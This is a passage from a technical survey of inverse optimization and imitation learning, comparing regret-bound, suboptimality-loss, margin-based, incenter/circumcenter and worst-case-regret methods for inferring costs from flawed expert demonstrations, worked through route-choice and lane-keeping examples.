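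A ranking is also a linear constraint on the cost, $\rho_c(\pi_i)\le\rho_c(\pi_j)$, but it gives different information from a bound on regret. If an observer knows that the driver on C did better than the driver on B, then $w$ is below 0.4 and C must be the best route, and the observer doesn't need an $\varepsilon$ to conclude this. But the two drivers who take A and C at $w=0.5$ do equally well, so they can't be strictly ranked, even though their regret bounds determine $w$ exactly. Kim and colleagues make the same point about experts who are equally good overall but skilled at different things.

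They also construct a case in which the ranking method picks a bad reward. Their dataset includes an expert with a declared bound of zero, so the bounded method treats this expert as optimal. The ranking method receives only the information that this expert beats the worst one, not that it also beats those in the middle. The example therefore shows the value of the extra information more than a flaw in ranking. An observer with both kinds of information can include them in a single linear programme.

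### Choosing the bound

The bound is in units of the true cost, which the observer doesn't know. Stating it makes sense only when someone can judge overall results without knowing what each action costs. In racing, for example, lap times show how far a test driver is behind a professional, even if nobody can say what each steering movement costs. It is much harder to quantify how far a household robot's teacher falls short.

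If the bound is too small, it excludes the true cost, often without warning. For the driver with $w=0.3$ who takes B, declaring 0.4 instead of 0.5 gives a range from 0.32 to 0.68, which looks reasonable but excludes 0.3. Comparing several experts sometimes exposes the error. If the drivers on A and C at $w=0.5$ each get a bound of 0.4, one bound implies $w\ge0.52$ and the other $w\le0.48$, so at least one is wrong. This check fails when the class of costs includes constant ones, because a constant cost satisfies any bounds, so the set of costs consistent with the bounds is never empty.

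If the bound is too large, the demonstrations no longer narrow down the expert's objective. At $\varepsilon=2$, a driver on B is compatible with every $w$ from 0 to 1. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes the same trade-off for uncertainty sets, where a small set may not protect the decision-maker and a large one leads to overcautious decisions with high regret.

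Doubling a cost doubles every regret, so whether a regret bound is large depends on how the observer scales the cost. In Kim and colleagues' theory, the rewards of all state-action pairs add up to 1, and the portal grid has 2,000 pairs (400 cells with five actions each). A policy's scaled total is a weighted average of these rewards, so if no pair has a reward above 0.1, no policy can beat another by more than 0.1. Under this normalisation, the experiment's bound of 0.1 allows every reward function that meets this condition, whatever the experts do. The bound still had an effect, because the selection rule alone would put the whole reward on a single pair. But the easy test for whether a new expert shrinks the set could succeed only if the earlier experts had visited fewer than ten pairs.

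When nobody knows the right bound, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose one and tightening it while watching the constraint violations and performance on validation data. This requires the observer to have an independent measure of good performance. Their 2024 paper compared two levels of slack, $0.01/\sqrt N$ and $0.001/\sqrt N$ for $N$ trajectories, and the smaller one worked better. Both shrink to zero as $N$ grows, so they allow for sampling error but not for an expert who keeps making the same mistake.

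In *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, Lin, Delage and Chan (2024) use data to choose the size of a set of possible costs. They fit a single cost to some of the observed decisions. For each remaining decision, they find the cost closest in direction to the fitted one that makes the decision exactly optimal. They then widen the set around the fitted cost until it includes such a cost for a chosen share of the remaining decisions, say 90%. If new decisions come from the same source, then with at least that probability the set will contain a cost that makes the next one optimal.

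In simulated route-planning problems, decisions that guarded against the whole set had 20 to 30% less regret under the true cost than decisions based on a single estimate. In problems of choosing items within a budget, the reduction was 40 to 57%. Most of the benefit came once the set covered half of the decisions, and beyond that performance levelled off or slightly worsened.

The guarantee applies to the costs people appear to act on, which may differ from the true costs. In the simulations, each person misjudged the costs independently, so the errors partly cancelled out. If every driver overestimated the danger of the same road, the method would centre its set on that shared error, and requiring higher coverage of their decisions might still not add the true cost to the set.

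## Fitting a cost with a convex regret loss

An observer who can't quantify the expert's errors can instead look for the cost under which the demonstrations have the least regret. The data then determine how much error to allow. Whether a solver can reliably find the best cost depends on whose choice the observer evaluates and which cost they use to evaluate it.

### The same regret with the costs swapped

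Suppose that every candidate cost is a weighted sum of known features, $c_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and that the true weights are $\theta^*$. For a single decision, let $a_E$ be the expert's action and $a_\theta$ the action a learner would take if it minimised $c_\theta$. The observer would ideally minimise the regret of the learner's choice under the true cost, against the best possible choice:

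$$R(\theta)=c_{\theta^*}(s,a_\theta)-\min_a c_{\theta^*}(s,a).$$

This is also called the "smart predict, then optimise" loss. The observer can't compute it without knowing $\theta^*$. Even if the observer knew $\theta^*$, the loss would be hard to minimise, because it depends on $\theta$ only through the choice $a_\theta$, which stays the same for a while as $\theta$ changes and then jumps.

The suboptimality loss reverses the roles. It is the regret of the expert's choice under the learned cost:

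$$\ell_\theta(s,a_E)=c_\theta(s,a_E)-\min_a c_\theta(s,a)=\max_a\ \theta\cdot\big(\phi(s,a_E)-\phi(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the only unknown. Each alternative action $a$ contributes a linear function of $\theta$, and the loss is convex because it is the maximum of these functions. Halfway between two weight vectors, whichever function is largest equals the average of its values at the two ends. Each of those values is at most the loss at that end, so the loss at the midpoint is at most the average of the losses at the ends. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) point out in *Learning in Inverse Optimization* that, for an optimal expert, the two quantities are the same regret function with its two costs swapped, and that this function is convex in one argument but not in the other.

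For the driver on the route menu who has a true $w$ of 0.3 and takes B, the learner's regret is a step function of the estimate. It is 0 for estimates below 0.4, where the learner takes C; 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6, where it takes B; and 2 above 0.6, where it takes A. The suboptimality loss at an estimate $w$ is $\max(0,\,5w-3,\,2-5w)$.

| Estimated $w$ | Learner's route | Learner's regret at the true $w=0.3$ | Regret of the expert's route B at the estimate |
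|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | C | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | C | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | A | 2 | 1 |

At an estimate of 0.8 the step function is flat, so trying nearby values doesn't show a solver which way to move. The suboptimality loss has a slope of 5 there, which the solver can follow down to 0.6. But the table also shows a drawback of replacing the step function with this loss. The loss is zero at 0.5, where the learner would repeat the driver's mistake, and positive at the true value. If the driver had correctly taken C, the loss would have been $\max(0,\,5w-2,\,10w-5)$, which is zero for every $w$ up to 0.4. Apart from the tie at 0.4, those are exactly the estimates that give the learner no regret. The loss is therefore a good substitute for the learner's regret as long as the expert is right.

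The same loss applies to tasks with many steps if $\phi$ holds discounted feature totals and the maximum is taken over whole policies. The loss is then the expert's total regret under $c_\theta$. Junca and Leiva traded off this regret against a prior guess, and a declared $\varepsilon$ would cap it.

The predictability loss, a more obvious way to fit a cost, penalises the distance between the expert's action and the learner's. It is not convex, and minimising it is NP-hard in general. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) starts from a loss of this kind and then switches to the suboptimality loss for tractability. The suboptimality loss is convex in the weights, even when the set of actions is discrete or otherwise nonconvex. The learner only needs a solver that finds the best action for a given cost.

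### Zero costs and contradictory drivers

A zero cost fits any data perfectly here too, so the observer has to normalise the weights. On the route menu the weights already add up to 1, which keeps the problem convex. When weights can have either sign, fixing their size is not a convex constraint. In one experiment, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues set the largest absolute weight to 1 and solved $2n$ linear programmes for $n$ features, one for each choice of that weight and its sign.

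Contradictory demonstrations cause a different problem. Suppose that one trip uses route A and another uses C. Their losses are

$$\max(0,\,3-5w,\,5-10w)\quad\text{and}\quad\max(0,\,5w-2,\,10w-5).$$

Between $w=0.4$ and $w=0.6$ the first is $3-5w$ and the second is $5w-2$, so the total is 1 throughout, and it is higher everywhere else. Convexity guarantees that the solver will find a minimum but not that there is only one, and here it could return anything from 0.4 to 0.6. (With a declared bound of 0.5 on each trip, the same data gave exactly 0.5.)

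The usual remedy is a regulariser, an extra term that expresses a preference among costs, as Junca and Leiva's prior guess did. With $N$ demonstrations, the observer minimises

$$\kappa\,\mathcal R(\theta)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_\theta(s_i,a_i),$$

where $\kappa$ is the weight on the preference. If $\mathcal R$ is the squared distance from a prior guess of $w=0.3$ and $\kappa$ is small, the solution is 0.4, the point on the flat stretch nearest the guess. A guess of 0.5 would give 0.5. The trips narrow $w$ down to a range, and the observer's prior opinion does the rest.

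### Adding a margin

A single driver on B also leaves a flat stretch, because the loss is zero from 0.4 to 0.6. At either end B only ties with another route, and a small error in the data would change the prediction. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues therefore require the expert's action to win by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. Their augmented suboptimality loss is

$$\ell^{\text{aug}}_\theta(s,a_E)=\max_a\big\{\theta\cdot\big(\phi(s,a_E)-\phi(s,a)\big)+d(a_E,a)\big\},$$

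where $d$ is a distance between actions, with $d(a_E,a_E)=0$. The added term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the loss is still a maximum of straight lines and still convex. If $d=1$ for every route other than the expert's, a driver on B gives

$$\max(0,\,5w-2,\,3-5w).$$

This has a single minimum at $w=0.5$, where B leads both other routes by 0.5.

The augmented loss is never smaller than $d(a_E,a_\theta)$, the distance between the expert's action and the learner's. At $a=a_\theta$, the first term in the maximum can't be negative, because $a_\theta$ has the lowest cost under $\theta$, so the maximum is at least $d(a_E,a_\theta)$. If $d=1$ for every action other than the expert's, a loss below 1 guarantees that the learner chooses the expert's action. On the menu, the loss is below 1 exactly when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

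The margin helps most with occasional mistakes. Suppose the driver with $w=0.3$ takes the correct route C nine times and mistakenly takes B once. The plain suboptimality loss is zero only at $w=0.4$, the one value at which both routes are optimal, and even a thousand correct trips would not move that minimum. A learner with that estimate is indifferent between the two routes. The total augmented loss is lowest at $w=0.2$, because the nine good trips outweigh the bad one, much as they would in a classifier. This estimate also differs from the true 0.3, but it gives C a cost of 2 and B a cost of 3, so the learner takes the correct route.

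The margin has a drawback when a driver is truly indifferent between routes. At $w=0.6$, routes A and B both cost 3, and the driver might take each once. The plain loss then identifies $w=0.6$ exactly, but the augmented losses add up to 2 for every $w$ from 0.5 to 0.8. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the augmented loss is guaranteed to reach zero for an optimal action only if some cost puts that action ahead of all others by the full margin, and that this is a strong assumption. The margin also doesn't identify a single $w$ when one driver takes A and another takes C. It raises their total loss from 1 to 3, but the total is still constant between 0.4 and 0.6, so the observer still needs the regulariser.

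The size of the margin is a modelling choice. *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) uses the augmented loss with an adjustable weight on the distance, and setting that weight to zero recovers the plain loss.

### Maximum margin planning

Roboticists drawing on machine learning had reached nearly the same formula much earlier. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted outdoor robots to navigate rough ground without engineers setting the cost of each kind of terrain by hand.

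Their method searches for weights under which the demonstrated path beats every other path by a margin that grows with how much the two paths differ. In the simplest version, this difference is the number of map cells that the planner visits but the teacher did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results after smoothing this count so that paths close to the teacher's were also acceptable. A slack variable lets a demonstration miss its margin, with a penalty. At the optimum, each slack equals the shortfall, and substituting it into the objective gives a regularised augmented suboptimality loss (or, in the version they used for their experiments, its square).

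They first write the problem as one quadratic programme, with a value function for each map and a constraint for each state-action pair. Solving that is at least as hard as solving the forward problem by linear programming, and planners for robots are much faster than general solvers. Ratliff and colleagues therefore train with the planner itself, repeating four steps:

1. Lower the cost of every cell the teacher avoided, so that wrong paths look better than they are.
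2. Run the planner on this altered map.
3. Compare the feature totals of the planner's path with those of the teacher's.
4. Raise the weights on features that the planner's path used more, and lower the weights on those the teacher's path used more.

The difference in step 3 is a subgradient, which generalizes the slope to convex functions with corners. On the route menu with margin 1, if $w$ starts at 0.8 and the driver takes B, the altered costs of A, B and C are 1, 3 and 4, so the planner picks A. The slope of the loss is 5, and a step of size 0.05 moves $w$ to 0.55, which cuts the loss from 2 to 0.75. With a constant step size, the method quickly gets close to the minimum and then hovers around it. Shrinking the steps makes it converge, but more slowly.

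In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained the program on different example paths across the same part of a map and tested it on another part. The robot kept to roads when the examples followed the road, and stayed out of sight when the examples were better hidden. This showed qualitatively that the weights carry over to new terrain.

The planner has to run for every demonstration at every step, which is slow for large problems. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues use one randomly chosen demonstration at each step and accept an approximate answer from the planner. They also replace the ordinary update with mirror descent, which can multiply the weights by a factor instead of adding to them. They prove that, on average, the gap to the minimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps, plus the average error of the approximate answers. In a test with 20 yes-or-no variables, they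 stopped each run of the planner after 0.03 seconds. Each of the three changes sped up training, and combining them was fastest.

### Choosing one cost when many fit

If the demonstrations are consistent, the suboptimality loss is zero for a set of costs, and the learner has to choose one. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, ask which choice minimizes the learner's worst-case regret on the next, unseen menu. They measure regret under the true cost, relative to the best action on the menu. To set a scale, they assume that the true weight vector has length 1 and that the features of any two actions on a menu are at most 1 apart.

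Suppose the learner plans with $\theta$, at an angle $\beta$ to the true weights $\theta^*$. Besbes and colleagues prove that its worst regret over all such menus is $\sin\beta$, or 1 if the angle is 90° or more. To see why, let $\delta$ be the features of the learner's action minus those of the best action. The learner preferred its own action, so $\theta\cdot\delta\le0$, and its regret is $\theta^*\cdot\delta$. For angles below 90°, the most harmful $\delta$ has length 1, is perpendicular to $\theta$, and points as close to the direction of $\theta^*$ as possible. The component of $\theta^*$ along this $\delta$ is $\sin\beta$, which is therefore the regret.

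The learner doesn't know $\theta^*$, so it should pick the direction that minimizes the largest angle to any consistent cost. This direction is the circumcenter of the set of consistent costs, and the minimized angle, $\alpha$, is the uncertainty angle. For $\alpha$ below 90°, the worst-case regret is at most $\sin\alpha$. Besbes and colleagues also show that for every such angle there is a set of costs for which no method can guarantee lower regret.

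On the route menu, a driver's choice of B is consistent with weight vectors from $(0.4,0.6)$ to $(0.6,0.4)$. The circumcenter is at $w=0.5$, and the uncertainty angle is about 11.3°, with a sine of about 0.196. If route B is closed again, A and C tie at $w=0.5$, so the learner might take A, which has a regret of 1 if the true $w$ is 0.4. The bound in the menu's units is the product of 0.196, the distance between the features of A and C (7.07), and the length of the true weight vector (0.72). This product is exactly 1, so the bound is tight in this example.

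The circumcenter is hard to find when there are many features. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even computing the largest angle between one candidate and any member of the set is NP-hard. This amounts to maximising a convex function over a region with flat faces. The maximum lies at a corner, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features.

They propose the incenter, the direction farthest from the boundary of the set. Each face of the boundary comes from one alternative that the expert rejected, and a simple linear formula gives the distance to it, so there is no need to search the corners. If the set has an interior, the incenter is the direction of the solution to the convex problem

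$$\min_\theta\ \|\theta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\cdot\big(\phi(s_i,a)-\phi(s_i,a_i)\big)\ \ge\ \|\phi(s_i,a)-\phi(s_i,a_i)\|_2\ \text{ for all }i\text{ and }a.$$

The constraints are again margin constraints. Penalising violations by the demonstrations, rather than forbidding them, gives the regularised augmented loss, which extends the incenter to data that no single cost function fits. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues know of no such extension for the circumcenter.

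With two features, as on the route menu, the consistent directions form an arc, and the circumcenter and incenter are both its midpoint. With three features, they can differ. If the cone of consistent costs is narrow and its cross-section is a triangle with one very wide angle, the smallest circle around the triangle is centred on its longest side, so the circumcenter lies on the boundary of the set. With that cost, the learner is indifferent between the expert's action and one the expert rejected. The incenter is inside the triangle and farther from the most distant corner than the circumcenter is, so its worst-case regret is higher. However, it allows the largest disturbance to the recorded comparisons before any of them changes sign.

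Which kind of protection matters more depends on how the observer will use the cost. An observer making one important decision from clean data has good reason to want the circumcenter. But its guarantee covers only a single decision, and Besbes and colleagues show that a learner who recomputes it after every observation can keep incurring regret at a constant rate. Observers with noisy records need the other kind of protection, and those with many features can rarely compute the circumcenter.

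### Tests on simulated decisions

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared these methods on random problems in which a simulated expert chose a set of items subject to constraints. Each test used ten random true costs, with 100 decisions to learn from and 100 new ones for evaluation. In the noisy test, the expert optimised a slightly different cost each time, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.05 on weights between $-1$ and 1. In the third test, half of the twelve variables were continuous. The table gives the total computing time in seconds.

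| Method | Consistent data | Noisy data | Partly continuous decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any consistent cost | 69 | – | – |
| Plain suboptimality loss | – | 230 | 607 |
| Incenter or augmented loss | 98 | 241 | 694 |
| Circumcenter | 1,323 | – | 5,954 |
| Predictability loss | 236 | 6,192 | 1,336 |

On consistent data, the incenter was clearly better than the circumcenter at recovering the weights, matching the expert's new decisions and keeping the true cost of the learner's choices low, and it took about a thirteenth of the time. The theorem is about the worst case, while the test averaged over random costs and menus, so the two results don't conflict. Two more elaborate versions that replace circular cones with elliptical ones were about as accurate as the incenter but took at least nine times as long. All three pick a cost well inside the consistent set, which Zattoni Scroccaro and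 colleagues suggest is why they did well.

On noisy data, the augmented loss and its elliptical version were the most accurate, and the augmented loss took only 5% longer than the plain one. The predictability loss, which targets the expert's actions directly, took about 26 times as long and was less accurate. For partly continuous decisions, the table shows a version that applies the margin only to the yes-or-no variables. Applying the margin to all variables helped slightly but took ten times as long.

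These results support the augmented loss for experts whose errors are small and independent, such as a driver who makes a small mistake on one trip in ten. The simulations did not include experts who make the same mistake every time.

### Reading waste as a preference

A driver who always takes B at $w=0.3$ gets an estimate of 0.5 from the augmented loss, and more trips don't change it. Even an obvious mistake can distort the estimate. Add to the menu a route D that takes 3 minutes, like B, but has a hazard score of 4 instead of 3. Nobody with positive weights on both features should take it. If a driver does, the suboptimality loss is

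$$\max(1-w,\ 4w-2,\ 3-6w),$$

which is lowest at $w=0.6$. The driver wasted a unit of hazard, and the fit shrinks that waste by making hazard matter less, until A becomes as good as B. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* calls such results compromise weights.

The new loss replaces the expert's action with the best available one that is at least as good on every feature, then measures the regret of that improved action. For the driver on D, the improved action is B, so the loss is zero for every $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 and the wasted hazard no longer affects the estimate. But when there are several candidates, the improved action depends on the weights, so the loss is a difference of two convex functions and a solver can get stuck in a local minimum. In five experiments with three optimisation methods each, the new loss produced smaller shortfalls against the observed actions in 14 of the 15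 comparisons. It was designed to reduce those shortfalls, so this is little evidence that it recovers the true weights better. It also can't help with the driver on B at $w=0.3$, since no route beats B on both features.

Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, raise a different objection, that nobody knows whether minimising the suboptimality loss keeps the learner's decisions close to the right ones when the data are noisy. They add a strongly convex penalty to the forward problem, so that the best decision is always unique and changes smoothly with the weights. The suboptimality loss of this modified problem is called a Fenchel–Young loss. It is smooth, and convex when the cost is linear in the weights, and they prove that it controls the distance between the learner's decisions and the right ones.

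Suppose the decision on the route menu is a probability for each route, and the penalty is the negative entropy of those probabilities. The modified driver's choice probabilities then follow the noisy-rationality formula, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed route. For one trip on A and one on C, the total loss has a single minimum at $w=0.5$, where the two routes are equally likely. The smoothing removes the flat stretch without a prior guess, but the observer has to choose the penalty's strength, much as $\beta$ has to be chosen in the noisy-rationality model.

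### Imitating a controller that plans ahead

This ambiguity matters little to an engineer who wants to copy a good controller with less computation. Model predictive control, a common method, simulates the system over many future steps, finds the best sequence of inputs, applies only the first and then starts again. It respects limits on the inputs but needs a lot of computation at every step. In *Learning for Control*, Akhtar, Kolarijani and Esfahani (2021) treat such a controller as the expert and fit a Q-function, so that the learner has to look only one step ahead.

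Their Q-function is quadratic in the input $u$:

$$Q_\theta(s,u)=u^\top\theta_{uu}u+2s^\top\theta_{su}u.$$

The method requires $\theta_{uu}$ to be at least the identity matrix, which excludes the zero function and gives the learner an easy convex problem to solve. If the limits on the inputs are linear, the fit becomes a semidefinite programme. The inner minimisation over $u$ enters the loss with a minus sign, and duality turns it into a minimisation over extra variables that can be solved together with $\theta$.

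For lane-keeping, set $\theta_{uu}=1$, so that $Q_\theta=u^2+2\theta xu$ and the learner steers by $u=-\theta x$. For an expert with gain $K$, the suboptimality loss is $(\theta-K)^2x^2$, so minimising it is ordinary least squares on the steering. The two methods differ when the steering is limited. Suppose it can't exceed 0.5 in either direction, and an expert with a gain of 0.6 is 2 units off centre. The expert would steer by $-1.2$ without the limit, but steers by $-0.5$ with it. A regression that ignores the limit gives a gain of 0.25 from this observation. The suboptimality loss is zero for every gain of 0.25 or more, because all of those controllers would also steer by $-0.5$.

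Akhtar and colleagues simulated a laboratory helicopter that moves about one axis, with an expert that planned 75 steps ahead. The error in the learner's input fell to nearly $10^{-4}$ within 10 seconds. A regression on the expert's cost values took about 120 seconds to reach the same error, although it used information that the suboptimality loss doesn't need. The learner computed each input in 0.12 milliseconds on average, about 14 times faster than the expert's 1.69 milliseconds. When they removed the expert after 50 seconds, the error rose only slightly.

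A quadratic function can't always represent such an expert exactly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (Dimanidis, Ok and Esfahani, 2026) notes that with a linear model, quadratic costs and linear constraints, the expert's Q-function is piecewise quadratic, and the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the planning horizon. Convexity therefore doesn't guarantee the good results on the helicopter, which are evidence about that task. The method also doesn't correct planning errors, so it would copy the gain of 0.6 from the lane-keeping expert who overestimates future costs.

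### Correcting the actions before fitting

Dimanidis and colleagues improve flawed demonstrations before learning from them. They work on offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner has only a fixed set of recordings, and they assume a known cost and a rough model of the system. They infer the disturbance at each step, such as a gust of wind, from the difference between the model's prediction and what happened. A predictive controller then replans each recorded moment with full knowledge of the disturbances that followed. No real controller could have this knowledge, but the replanned actions are better demonstrations than the originals. The learner fits a Q-function to them with the suboptimality loss, using only past information.

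The hindsight comparison is valid if the disturbances would have occurred whatever the controller did. This holds for wind but not for a model error that depends on the vehicle's speed, because different actions would have changed the error. For linear models, Dimanidis and colleagues also derive an exact convex version that plans for the worst disturbance within a fixed distance of the recorded one.

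On a simulated quadrotor under an unknown oscillating force, their learner used 3,000 samples. Conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method, needed about ten times as many to match its performance. The comparison isn't quite even, because their learner started from a linear approximation of the true dynamics, while conservative Q-learning had no model of the quadrotor.

Another experiment used the suboptimality loss alone to copy the recorded actions of two simulated walking robots, without improving them. The scores below are from the end of training, and the last column gives the best score among five established methods.

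| Robot and number of samples | Recorded behaviour | Suboptimality loss | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 5,000 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| Hopper, 1 million | 44.3 | 51.7 | 84.7 |
| Walker, 10,000 | 65.9 | 42.2 | 54.4 |
| Walker, 1 million | 62.1 | 71.8 | 85.4 |

These figures don't support Dimanidis and colleagues' claim of state-of-the-art performance with little data. The method is competitive on the small hopper dataset and behind on the other three. Its scores are higher if one picks the best point in training (83.8 on the small hopper dataset, for example), but finding that point requires trying the policy on the robot, which offline learning is meant to avoid. The reductions in model size and training time are more impressive. The walker model has 9,390 parameters, against at least 215,814 for the other methods, and a pass through training takes 1.24 seconds instead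 of 96 or more.

The gap on the large datasets is expected, because the established methods use the recorded rewards to improve on the recorded behaviour, whereas the suboptimality loss uses only the actions and fits a Q-function under which they are as close to optimal as possible. With a million samples, it performed somewhat better than the recorded behaviour but much worse than the methods that used rewards.

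## Penalising the learner's actions by worst-case regret

A learner that only has to act can keep a set $\mathcal Q$ of plausible Q-functions instead of settling on one cost, and choose its action probabilities to limit the worst-case harm over the set. This suits a learner that is unsure of the value function, because a Q-function combines the immediate cost with the costs that follow.

### A convex penalty

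Let $d(s)$ be the share of time spent in state $s$, and let $Q(s,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$ be the average Q-value of the actions that policy $\pi$ takes there. The penalty is the worst-case regret of the learner's actions against the expert's:

$$L(\pi)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}F_Q(\pi),\qquad F_Q(\pi)=\sum_s d(s)\,\big[Q(s,\pi)-Q(s,\pi_E)\big].$$

If $d$ is fixed, each $F_Q$ is linear in the learner's action probabilities. $L$ is then a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex in those probabilities for the same reason as the suboptimality loss, whatever the shape of $\mathcal Q$. With finitely many Q-functions, the learner can solve a linear programme that minimises $t$ subject to $F_Q(\pi)\le t$ for every $Q$. If a neural network outputs the probabilities, $L$ need not be convex in the network's weights.

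Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, use this penalty with $d=d_E$, the distribution of states in the expert's recordings. They rely on an identity known as the performance-difference lemma:

$$\rho_c(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi_E)=\sum_s d_E(s)\,\big[Q^\pi_c(s,\pi)-Q^\pi_c(s,\pi_E)\big],$$

where $Q^\pi_c$ is the cost of taking an action now and following the learner's policy afterwards. If $\mathcal Q$ contains $Q^\pi_c$, then $L(\pi)$ is at least the learner's true regret against the expert, and a low penalty guarantees a low regret.

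The SPOIL algorithm alternates between finding the candidate Q-function that is worst for the current policy and shifting probability away from actions that score poorly under it. The set of candidates must contain the Q-function of every policy the learner might try, which is a strong requirement. But Moulin and colleagues assume nothing about the expert, who may be erratic or react to the whole history.

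### When the states depend on the learner

By the same lemma with the two policies swapped, the learner's regret also equals the average of $Q^{\pi_E}_c(s,\pi)-Q^{\pi_E}_c(s,\pi_E)$ over the states the learner visits, where $Q^{\pi_E}_c$ is computed with the expert taking over after one action. The set then needs to contain only the expert's Q-function. But the state distribution depends on the learner's earlier choices, so the proof of convexity fails.

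Suppose turning left at a junction leads straight home, while turning right leads to a second junction. Both routes have the same cost, except that a wrong turn at the second junction adds 1. The expert always turns left at the first junction and would turn correctly at the second. A learner that turns right at the first junction with probability $p$ and then takes the wrong turn at the second with probability $q$ has regret $pq$. The regret is zero at $p=1,q=0$ and at $p=0,q=1$, but 0.25 halfway between them, so it is not convex in $(p,q)$.

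Using the expert's states avoids the product but makes the penalty pessimistic. The expert never reaches the second junction, so that junction gets no weight. Since the learner might do anything there, $\mathcal Q$ must include a Q-function under which going right costs 1 more. The penalty becomes $p$, which is convex but also applies to a learner that would never take the wrong turn.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, restore convexity by learning one time step at a time. Their algorithm, OVI, chooses the action probabilities for the first step and freezes them. It then runs the learner to see which states the learner reaches at the second step, asks the expert what to do there, and repeats. The distribution of states at each step is therefore fixed before OVI chooses the probabilities for that step. In the example, once $p$ is frozen, $pq$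 is linear in $q$. Freezing early decisions is safe here because copying the expert gives zero penalty at every later step, whatever state the learner has reached.

### Copying or hedging

In the fork example from the discussion of planning errors, the expert went left because it underestimated the later cost. The learner knows only that the cost of going right is between 1 lower and 3 higher than the cost of going left. It goes right with probability $p$.

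The learner's regret relative to the expert is $p$ times the extra cost of going right. In the worst case this is $3p$, which is smallest at $p=0$, so the learner should copy the expert.

Against the best action, the learner can lose in two ways. If right is 3 dearer, its regret is $3p$. If right is 1 cheaper, its regret is $1-p$, because it loses 1 whenever it goes left. The worst case is

$$\max(3p,\ 1-p),$$

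which is lowest at $p=1/4$, where both terms equal 0.75. Copying the expert has a worst case of 1.

As on the route menu, the benchmark alone changes the answer. When the learner measures regret against the expert, copying always scores zero, and the learner departs from the expert only if it is sure to gain. The minimax theorem makes this exact when $\mathcal Q$ is closed, bounded and convex and the state distribution is fixed:

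$$\min_\pi L(\pi)=-\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \sum_s d(s)\,\big[Q(s,\pi_E)-\min_a Q(s,a)\big].$$

The sum on the right is the expert's average suboptimality loss. The learner can therefore guarantee an improvement equal to the smallest loss that any Q-function in the set gives the expert. If the Q-functions in the set all made right better than left by between 1 and 3, the learner could guarantee an improvement of 1 by going right. In the original example, some Q-functions in the set make left optimal, so the guaranteed improvement is zero.

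Regret against the best action is the better benchmark when the expert may be badly wrong, but if the expert was correct to go left, copying has no regret, while hedging can have as much as 0.75. The gain from hedging also depends on how wrong the expert could be. If going right could lower the cost by at most $a$ or raise it by at most $b$, the learner should go right with probability $a/(a+b)$, and its worst-case regret is $ab/(a+b)$. With $a=0.2$ and $b=3$, this is 0.1875, against 0.2 for copying, so a learner with a nearly optimal expert has little reason to hedge.

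Regret against the best action is still convex in the learner's probabilities, since the term it subtracts doesn't depend on them. However, finding the worst Q-function is harder than it is for regret against the expert, because the function to maximise is convex in $Q$ rather than linear. Maximising it can require checking every combination of best actions across the states. A single state requires solving one linear problem per action, but when many states share one Q-function, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states.

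More demonstrations don't necessarily remove the difference between the benchmarks. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) studies a learner that faces a new menu in each round and sees the expert's choice afterwards. The learner's total regret against the expert's choices is at most a constant plus a term that grows with the square root of the expert's total shortfall. The bound on its regret against the best choices also includes the whole shortfall, and even a randomised learner can't avoid this term in general.

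For example, suppose each choice is a number between $-1$ and 1, and its cost is either the number itself or its negative. The expert always picks 0, which is 1 worse than the best choice under either cost. Whatever the learner picks, its regrets under the two costs add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, which is no better than the expert's.

### Steering errors in linear control

In the lane-keeping problem the actions are continuous, and regret has a simple formula. The Q-function is $qx^2+ru^2+p(x+u)^2$, a quadratic in the steering $u$ with leading coefficient $r+p$. It is lowest at the optimal action $u^*$, so completing the square gives

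$$Q^*(x,u)-V^*(x)=(r+p)\,(u-u^*)^2.$$

With several variables, this becomes $(u-u^*)^\top(R+B^\top PB)(u-u^*)$. In the running example, $r=p=1$, and the best action at $x=1$ is $-0.5$. Steering by $-0.6$ instead gives a regret of $2\times0.1^2=0.02$.

This is the loss from one mistake followed by perfect driving. A driver who always uses a gain of 0.6 makes such a mistake at every step, and the losses add up to the 2.4% found earlier.

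Squared error therefore correctly measures a steering mistake if the target is the optimal action. If the target is a flawed expert's action, it can even have the wrong sign. For example, if the expert steers by $-0.6$ and the learner by $-0.5$, the formula with the expert's action in place of $u^*$ gives the learner a penalty of 0.02, even though the learner does 0.02 better than the expert.

Hedging also looks different here. Suppose the learner knows that $r=1$ but only that the future cost lies between $x^2$ and $1.5x^2$. The best action at $x=1$ is then somewhere between $-0.5$ and $-0.6$. Against the expert, who steers by $-0.6$, the learner should copy, because the expert may be exactly right. Against the best action, the worst-case regret of steering by $-k$ is

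$$\max\big(2(k-0.5)^2,\ 2.5(0.6-k)^2\big),$$

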